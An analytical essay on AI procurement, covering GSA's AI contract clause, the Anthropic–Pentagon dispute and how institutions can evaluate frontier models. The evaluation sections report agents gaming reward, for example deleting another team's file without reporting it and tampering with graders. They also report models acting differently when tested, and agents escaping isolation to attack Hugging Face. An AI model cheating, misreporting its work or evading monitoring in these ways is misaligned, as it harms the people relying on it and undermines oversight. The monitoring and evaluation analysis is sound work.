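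| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | AI the government buys, including office tools in which a language model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors maximise their use of models from American companies | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down for fully open models or open-source components |
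| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Vendor liable, with no cap | Capped, and due only if the vendor fails to fix the problem after written notice | At most 25% of the affected order |

The change in scope matters most for AI embedded in ordinary software. The June draft would have excluded an AI assistant built into a word processor. The final clause covers such tools if they handle government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert.

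The clause still prevails over the vendor's own terms. This mattered far more in March, when almost any limit on use would have conflicted with a licence for all lawful purposes. Will's list of changes in the final version does not include a return of that licence. If the licence is gone, a developer's usage policy has much less to conflict with.

The changes partly relieved critics of the neutrality rules. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, quoted in the title of *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), said they reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Vendors must still document their neutrality testing on request, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know what that phrase meant and feared an administration could use it to reject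 vendors whose content it disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but would have less opportunity than under the drafts.

Anex-Ries is probably right about the wording of the neutrality rules. But the government also gained the right to suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with a performance problem. An official could use this power to pressure a vendor without mentioning ideology. An agency could also use it if it found a dangerous fault and could not wait for the vendor to admit it.

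GSA's retreat also shows the limits of a large buyer's leverage, since asking for AI made entirely in the United States could not make vendors able to supply it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had already refused a demand like the one in the March draft. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the conditions Anthropic rejected in its dispute with the Defense Department included use for any lawful purpose.

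Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The department wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

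Both sides explained their positions publicly in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. He also warned that AI could combine scattered records, many of them legally available, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a company dictate terms for military operations.

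The assurances would have restricted the department little in practice if it did not want these uses, and Anthropic would have gained little from repeating the prohibition in a contract if the law already banned them. The two sides disagreed about who would interpret the limits in a doubtful case, and a general statement that neither wanted mass surveillance could not settle that.

When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes an order to all federal agencies to stop using its products. The designation ended the department's own use of Claude and also restricted defence contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon. Telling a supplier's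 other customers to avoid it does much more harm than ending one contract, which the supplier can recover from.

### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

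On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

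The rulings differ more in tone than in law, since each court considered a different power. One valid designation was still enough to harm Anthropic, because it let the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Neither court had to decide whether the limits Anthropic wanted were wise.

A month later, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on October 27 that another part of the government, GSA, would offer agencies 40% off the price of using Claude models, with no minimum purchase. One government can treat the same company as a security risk and a preferred supplier without quite contradicting itself, because the appeals court was concerned with national-security functions, and an office that summarises public comments has less reason to worry about a model that refuses to help with a weapon.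 Still, the discount suggests that GSA did not regard Anthropic's products as dangerous in general.

### The case for the buyer

The department's argument would apply to any supplier. It holds that a software company should not be able to forbid the military to do something the law allows. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors.

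The argument assumes, first, that the government is accountable for how it uses AI. It is more accountable than a private company, but less so for secret programmes, because voters cannot judge them. A developer's limits on how its model is used don't necessarily solve this problem. The developer may see very little of what happens on a classified network, and if it cannot check how the military uses its model, it has to trust the military to follow its usage policy.

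The argument also assumes that the law sets the right limits, but the law leaves much about the two disputed uses unsettled. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it had bought commercial phone location data, that the data included Americans' phones, and that it believed it did not need a warrant. Searching such records for millions of people would once have taken a huge number of analysts, and AI makes it possible with far fewer. A Pentagon directive on weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes therefore lets the buyer set some of its own limits. Defenders of the department can fairly answer that Congress should close these gaps, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for a law.

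A vendor that declines to sell also decides less than the argument implies, because the buyer can go elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the break with Anthropic. The department's complaint would be more serious if only one company could supply a model good enough for the work, or if all the leading developers imposed the same limit, because vendors would then be making policy for the whole country.

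The department's best point is that a commander needs to know before an operation what a system will refuse to do, and a supplier that can update the model can change what it refuses. The appeals court accepted that fear as reasonable. But a contract can deal with much of it. The draft clause's 30-day overlap and advance notice would let a customer test a new version before depending on it, and the parties could agree on a written list of refusals. These measures would work badly if the supplier meant to deceive its customer, because a test might miss a hidden change. The two courts differed widely on whether Anthropic posed such a threat.

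### The case for the supplier's limits

Anthropic's defenders worry that if the government can require a developer to remove safeguards as a condition of sale, its purchasing power can weaken oversight as easily as strengthen it.

Some safeguards, however, are not worth keeping. A filter designed for the public might stop a detective from summarising evidence of child abuse, or a government security analyst from studying a computer virus. Vendors often cannot foresee such work, and an agency has good reason to ask the vendor to turn the filter off. The March draft treated these refusals the same as a refusal to help with mass surveillance. A better clause would have let agencies request specific exceptions and required a record of who approved them.

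When a vendor's limit on how its AI is used disappears, the public loses more if there are few other checks. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, White House rules still require testing, human oversight and appeals, at least on paper. National security systems are exempt from those rules, so a developer's refusal to allow certain uses may be one of the few outside checks left, even if the developer can hardly monitor what happens after the sale.

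Developers may also relax their limits without government pressure, such as when they need revenue or their leadership changes, and the public has no vote on that either. Anyone who relies on suppliers to restrain the state has to hope that the supplier with the strictest limits also has a product the state cannot do without.

Another worry is that the federal neutrality rules could affect other customers. If a vendor retrains a model to pass the government's tests, it may well sell the same model to schools and hospitals, which would then get an administration's idea of neutrality without having asked for it. The ban on refusals would probably not have had this effect, because vendors could have removed a filter for agencies and kept it for everyone else.

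I think the government has the better claim to decide what it may lawfully do, and Anthropic to decide what it will sell. These claims are compatible as long as either side can refuse the deal. It would have been hard to object if the department had ended the contract and bought from a competitor, but the supply chain designation went well beyond that. If the government can punish a company for asking for limits in negotiations, other suppliers will learn not to ask, whatever the courts eventually decide about Anthropic. Congress could prevent much of the argument by writing its own limits on autonomous weapons and on the surveillance of Americans with purchased data, which would bind the department whichever company's model it used.

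## What institutions can check about the most capable models

The Pentagon could argue with a developer over what its models would refuse to do, but a hospital group can usually only choose among the models on sale, so it needs to know how they differ. Suppose that in late 2026 a hospital group wants an AI agent to handle rejected insurance claims. The agent would read the insurer's letter, search the patient's record, work out what went wrong and draft an appeal. One batch of claims takes an experienced clerk a full day. Several frontier models (the most capable available) could probably do the job. The group can consult the developers' own reports, public benchmarks and independent trackers, and run a trial on its own claims.

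### The developer's figures

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests they ran and the risks they found. A system card can cover dangers that a hospital cannot test for, such as help with making weapons. But the developer chooses the tests and how to present the results.

The figures can also change quickly. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had dropped to 2% by that evening. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had fixed the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.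 The correction may well have been right, but a reviewer who copied the original figure would have recorded one that OpenAI no longer stood by that evening.

Public benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on many models, which makes it easier to compare developers. They become less reliable when the answers leak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of these benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. A hospital that used the original scores would have been comparing, in part, how well the models could find the answers.

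### Cheating and guessing

Independent trackers avoid some of these problems by writing their own tests and keeping questions private. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in early December 2026. Among other things, it measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Similarly, an agent at the hospital could clear the backlog by marking difficult claims as resolved.

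Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the best and worst models is too large for a margin of that size to explain.

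*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. The firm also calls this the hallucination rate. It is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2026 the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

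The guessing rate counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so Astra's 59% is not the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines the other 16. Its guessing rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, but 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model answers 50 correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 48. Its guessing rate is 4%, and so is the share of its answers that are wrong. The first model answers more questions correctly, but a clerk who cannot check the answers is better off with the second. A low guessing rate is not enough to make a model useful, though. A model that declined every question would score zero, and in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

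Gray Swan also tests how well models resist prompt injection, which matters because the hospital's agent would open letters and attachments from outside. The figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Measure | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
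| Guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 different prompt injections | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

The model that cheated least also guessed often, so the hospital has to decide which fault would do more damage and which it can correct itself. It could reduce guessing by giving the agent the insurer's rulebook and requiring a page reference for every rule it cites, which a clerk can check in seconds. A claim falsely marked as resolved is harder to spot, so the hospital might prefer Astra for this job, while Argon might be safer for a tool that answers nurses' factual questions. In either case, the hospital can avoid a great deal of trouble by ruling out the models that scored worst in the table, which requires no statisticians or bargaining power.

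### From test scores to ordinary work

The 0.8% score is an average over 25 scenarios, so the hospital's agent could cheat in a much larger or smaller share of batches. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. At the hospital, that model might cheat every day or never, depending on whether the work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so a buyer can look for the ones most like its own work.

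Cheating also depends heavily on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared log of their teammates' work. When the log was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An organisation that runs many agents with a shared log should therefore remove rejected cheats from it, because labelling them as rejected is not enough.

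Guessing rates on a test do not carry over to practical work either. Artificial Analysis built the first version of its test from 6,000 automatically generated questions in six fields. The test measures what a model can recall, which is a different task from answering questions when the model can look things up. If a billing agent knew or could find the answers to 98 of every 100 questions, a 59% guessing rate on the other two would produce about one wrong answer per 100 questions.

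User reports cannot show how often agents misbehave. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe and 41% as harmless. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble.

The hospital could learn more from its own trial, using old claims whose outcomes it knows, much as Michigan tested its sepsis alert on past patients. Suppose it gives each model 20 old batches and has clerks check the results. They would almost certainly catch a model that cheats in 62.8% of batches. A model that cheats in 4% would have a 56% chance of cheating at least once during the trial, and one that cheats in 0.8% would have only a 15% chance. Twenty batches are therefore enough to rule out a model that cheats often, but not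 to rank models that rarely cheat. To show with 95% confidence that a model cheats less than 1% of the time, the hospital would need about 300 batches without a single cheat.

Those calculations assume that the clerks notice every cheat. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The hospital could do something similar by telling the agent never to close a claim without a reply from the insurer, leaving the "close" button working in a test copy of the system, and counting how often the agent closes a claim anyway.

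### When the approved model changes

By the time the trial ends, the developer may have replaced the model. Gray Swan's five newest reports, on models from Google and OpenAI, are all dated between November 10 and 18. Two of them cover versions of Gemini 4. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%, but an approval list that lists only "Gemini 4" would allow either. Newer models are often better (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%), but the hospital cannot assume that every update will be better for its own task.

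Institutions can also lose access to a model suddenly. In *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, McIntosh, of RMIT University Vietnam, recalls that Anthropic released its Fable model on a Tuesday in June 2026, and that by Friday the American government had suspended access for foreign nationals on national security grounds. Anthropic had to take the model offline, though it later restored access. McIntosh thinks most universities could not have said on that Friday which courses depended on the model or how long it would take to switch to another.

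Universities are used to a slower pace. McIntosh gives the example of a working group that spends 14 months on a policy for assessing students. Staff use AI without waiting for a policy. In a 2026 survey of American higher education staff that McIntosh cites, 94% used AI tools for work and 56% used tools their institution had not provided. Nearly half of respondents and 38% of executive leaders knew of no policy on such use.

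McIntosh would have a named person follow new models and how staff actually use AI, and would require the committee to consider that person's advice. McIntosh would not speed up the committee, since deliberation makes its decisions legitimate. Appointing an adviser is cheap and sensible, but advice cannot help much if the committee won't meet for months. A hospital could go further by letting the same person suspend a model immediately, while reserving approval for the committee.

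The committee could also approve conditions for replacing the model with a new version. The new version might have to pass the same 20 batches and the planted-shortcut test, and run alongside the old one for a few weeks, as the General Services Administration wanted for federal agencies. The developer would need to keep the old version available long enough to do this. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would avoid this problem because the hospital's copy changes only when the hospital changes it. But the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, so the hospital would get more stability but worse behaviour.

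### Checking a day's work

After a hospital approves an agent, someone still has to check its work. If a clerk fully redoes each batch, the hospital saves nothing. Suppose the hospital processes 240 batches a year and checks one in five, or about four a month. If the agent cheats in 4% of batches, the clerks have a 15% chance of seeing a case in a given month. They will probably find one within a year, but about ten bad batches will have gone through by the end of that year.

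Longer tasks may also leave more room for cheating. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a report by the evaluation group METR, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. These were hard evaluation tasks, so the hospital's rate could be much lower. The finding is still worrying because these runs looked fine until someone examined how the agents had done the work.

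Logs make this examination easier. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The hospital should therefore insist on a complete record of the agent's actions, because the finished appeal alone leaves out the best evidence. It should use software to search that record for warning signs, such as a claim closed without a letter from the insurer.

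Software that reads logs can miss things too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to find cheating in its tests and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST similarly warns that its own figures show what its tool detected, not how any model behaves in general.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Anthropic's own account of such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and describes agents that reason explicitly about how to fool the program that grades them. A model that behaves well mainly when it recognises a test would get a misleadingly good score from any tracker. Ordinary institutions have a modest advantage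 because their real work does not look like a test. If the hospital quietly checks a sample of live batches, the agent has few clues about which ones a clerk will read.

### Harm to people outside the institution

The hospital has good reasons to look for false claims and leaked records, because it would suffer the consequences, but much less reason to check whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power company. Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try again, and Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least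 once.

A public-spirited hospital could consider these figures when it chooses a model, and a group of large buyers might persuade a developer to improve. But rejecting the model would not stop an attacker with a personal account. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because someone running a private copy can remove the safeguards and has no administrator overseeing them. Developers and governments must therefore bear most of the responsibility for these harms.

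Some of the most serious incidents do not involve a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during British tests. No school, hospital or employer had approved these uses or could have refused them. The same is true whenever developers use a model internally before selling it, or use one they have decided not to sell.

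Outsiders can investigate such incidents only if the developer lets them in. OpenAI gave three reviewers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a total of six days on its premises, and they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. After they raised questions, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, which METR says greatly improved the report. The review shows what outside experts can learn about internal systems, but such a review is far beyond a hospital's means.

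### When the developer chooses the institution

Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it selects. This reverses the usual relationship, since the developer decides which institutions are fit to use the model. One argument for restricting a model with strong cybersecurity skills is that attackers as well as defenders can use it to find weaknesses in software. A selected company can look for them in its own systems and fix those it finds before attackers get a comparable model.

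Excluded institutions may still benefit indirectly. Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026) reports that Cisco, a network equipment and security company, is adding Mythos to AI Defense, its product for protecting companies' AI systems. The hospital could buy that product and have Mythos probe its claims agent for weaknesses. It could also install fixes from selected software makers, or search its systems with the best model on general sale. But as a Cisco customer, the hospital would see only the product's reports, and could not test Mythos the way it tested the models for its claims agent.

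Selecting who gets early access could also widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. A technology company is an obvious choice because it has security staff who can use such a model safely. A small hospital running old software may need the help more but be less able to act on a list of 200 weaknesses. A developer could give access to a shared security centre that serves many hospitals. It could also publish its selection criteria, because without them an excluded hospital cannot tell whether the developer judged it unsafe, thought it unimportant or never considered it.

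### Hiring a reviewer

Institutions that cannot examine a model themselves can hire an outside reviewer. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) divides these reviewers into three groups. The first is established audit and law firms, which have reputations to protect. The second is specialist start-ups, which may know more about AI but have little reputation to lose. The third is publicly accredited bodies, such as the "notified bodies" that can certify products under the EU's AI Act.

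Gatekeeper theory relies on reputation because an auditor with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk them all by covering up for one. Langenbucher explains why this may fail for AI. An auditing start-up with three clients might reasonably expect to grow faster by being lenient. An established firm may earn more from selling consulting services to a client than from auditing it. A poor review also doesn't hurt the reviewer's reputation if nobody can tell afterwards that it was poor.

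Some scholars of financial markets would therefore make gatekeepers strictly liable, so that an auditor would pay for certain losses even if it had taken reasonable care. Courts would not have to decide how much care was enough, and the auditor would have a strong reason to check carefully. Langenbucher rejects this approach for AI. Accountants largely agree on what their terms mean, but experts still dispute what "fair" or "explainable" means for an AI system, and the laws keep changing. A reviewer usually sees only part of the system and checks for only one problem, such as bias, while the public may take the certificate to mean that the whole product is safe. A cautious reviewer would respond to the threat of unpredictable lawsuits by demanding many unnecessary checks. If it could not tell honest clients from dishonest ones, it would have to charge both for the risk, which might drive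 the honest ones away.

These are good reasons not to make a reviewer pay for everything an AI product does. They are weaker when the reviewer states simple facts, such as whether it tested a particular version on a particular date or ran 300 tasks rather than 30, because these facts don't depend on anyone's definition of fairness. A law could hold reviewers strictly liable for such statements and require only reasonable care for their judgements.

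Langenbucher proposes two layers of disclosure instead of strict liability. Reviewers would publish their general methods and standards, and each product would receive a short certificate or score. Policymakers and competitors could then compare methods without seeing a client's secrets. Reviewers would also have to meet accreditation and independence rules based on those for notified bodies, which must have competent staff and may not have helped design the system they assess. Each client would have something like an audit committee to help lawyers, programmers and board members understand one another.

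Under the AI Act, notified bodies, which are accredited outside assessors, deal with the companies that provide AI systems and never directly with deployers such as the hospital. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, except for some biometric ones. As a result, often no accredited outsider has examined the product the hospital wants.

### Certificates for agents and conditions from insurers

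Companies can already get a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. Like the Joint Commission's certification of hospitals, the certificate can show that a company has a sound procedure but not that its agent handles claims correctly.

A useful certificate for an agent would have to be much narrower. Like a useful workplace approval, it would cover one model with set permissions. It would list the tests the agent passed, and lapse if the model version, standing instructions or permissions changed. Vaid's experiments suggest that it should also state whether the agent works alone or sees other agents' work. The certificate might last only a few weeks, and repeated paper certificates would be expensive, so the certifier would do better to design an automatic test that the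 institution could run after every update.

Insurers could also influence how institutions use AI. If the hospital's insurer excluded losses caused by AI agents, the hospital would have to pay for them itself. That would give it a stronger reason to be careful but no help in finding faults. An insurer that covered the losses could require logs, limits on the agent's permissions or an outside review as a condition. Langenbucher notes that insurers might insist on external reviewers to reduce their losses. An insurer with many hospital customers would see claims from all of them and might notice a faulty product before any one hospital did. But insurers are only concerned with losses they have to pay. If a model helps an attacker whom nobody can connect to the hospital, the hospital's insurer has no more reason to worry about it than the hospital does.

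### Who pays the reviewer

One objection to hired reviewers is that the company under review often chooses and pays them. The French manufacturer PIP, which made breast implants from industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, had appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. A patient who sued argued that surprise inspections, or checking invoices and delivery notes, would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the certifier had no general duty to do either. German courts then cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts held it liable for the same conduct. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

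That case shows that a certificate may mean little when the client can decide what the certifier sees, though it does not show that the fees corrupted the certifier. An AI developer that supplies test logs to a reviewer can also decide what the reviewer sees.

Evaluators of frontier models have tried to address conflicts of interest with rules and disclosure. A standard called AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires them to publish and follow a policy on such conflicts. One such policy, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, bars the non-profit from accepting funding that would give anyone editorial control and commits it to disclosing whether a developer paid for an evaluation. In 2025 Transluce received no money from AI developers, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. METR took no payment for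 its investigation of OpenAI other than free use of models. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to developers.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors need not reveal their stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report.

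Better rules could close most of these gaps. For example, a standard could require evaluators to wait two years after leaving a developer and to disclose job offers. The fear of losing access is harder to remove, but it applies much less to models on general sale, which evaluators can test without an invitation. Publishing data helps because a rival can repeat a test that looks too generous. For internal models and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders still depend on the developer's goodwill unless a law gives them a right of entry.

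Buyers could also pay for reviews themselves. If each of the more than 600 public bodies in the GovAI Coalition contributed $1,000 a year, they would have over $600,000, enough to run the same tests on every major new model and publish the results. The reviewers would then be paid by organisations that suffer when a model fails. Reviewers might still face pressure to approve a product that many members had already bought, so the coalition would need to agree on the tests before it saw the scores.
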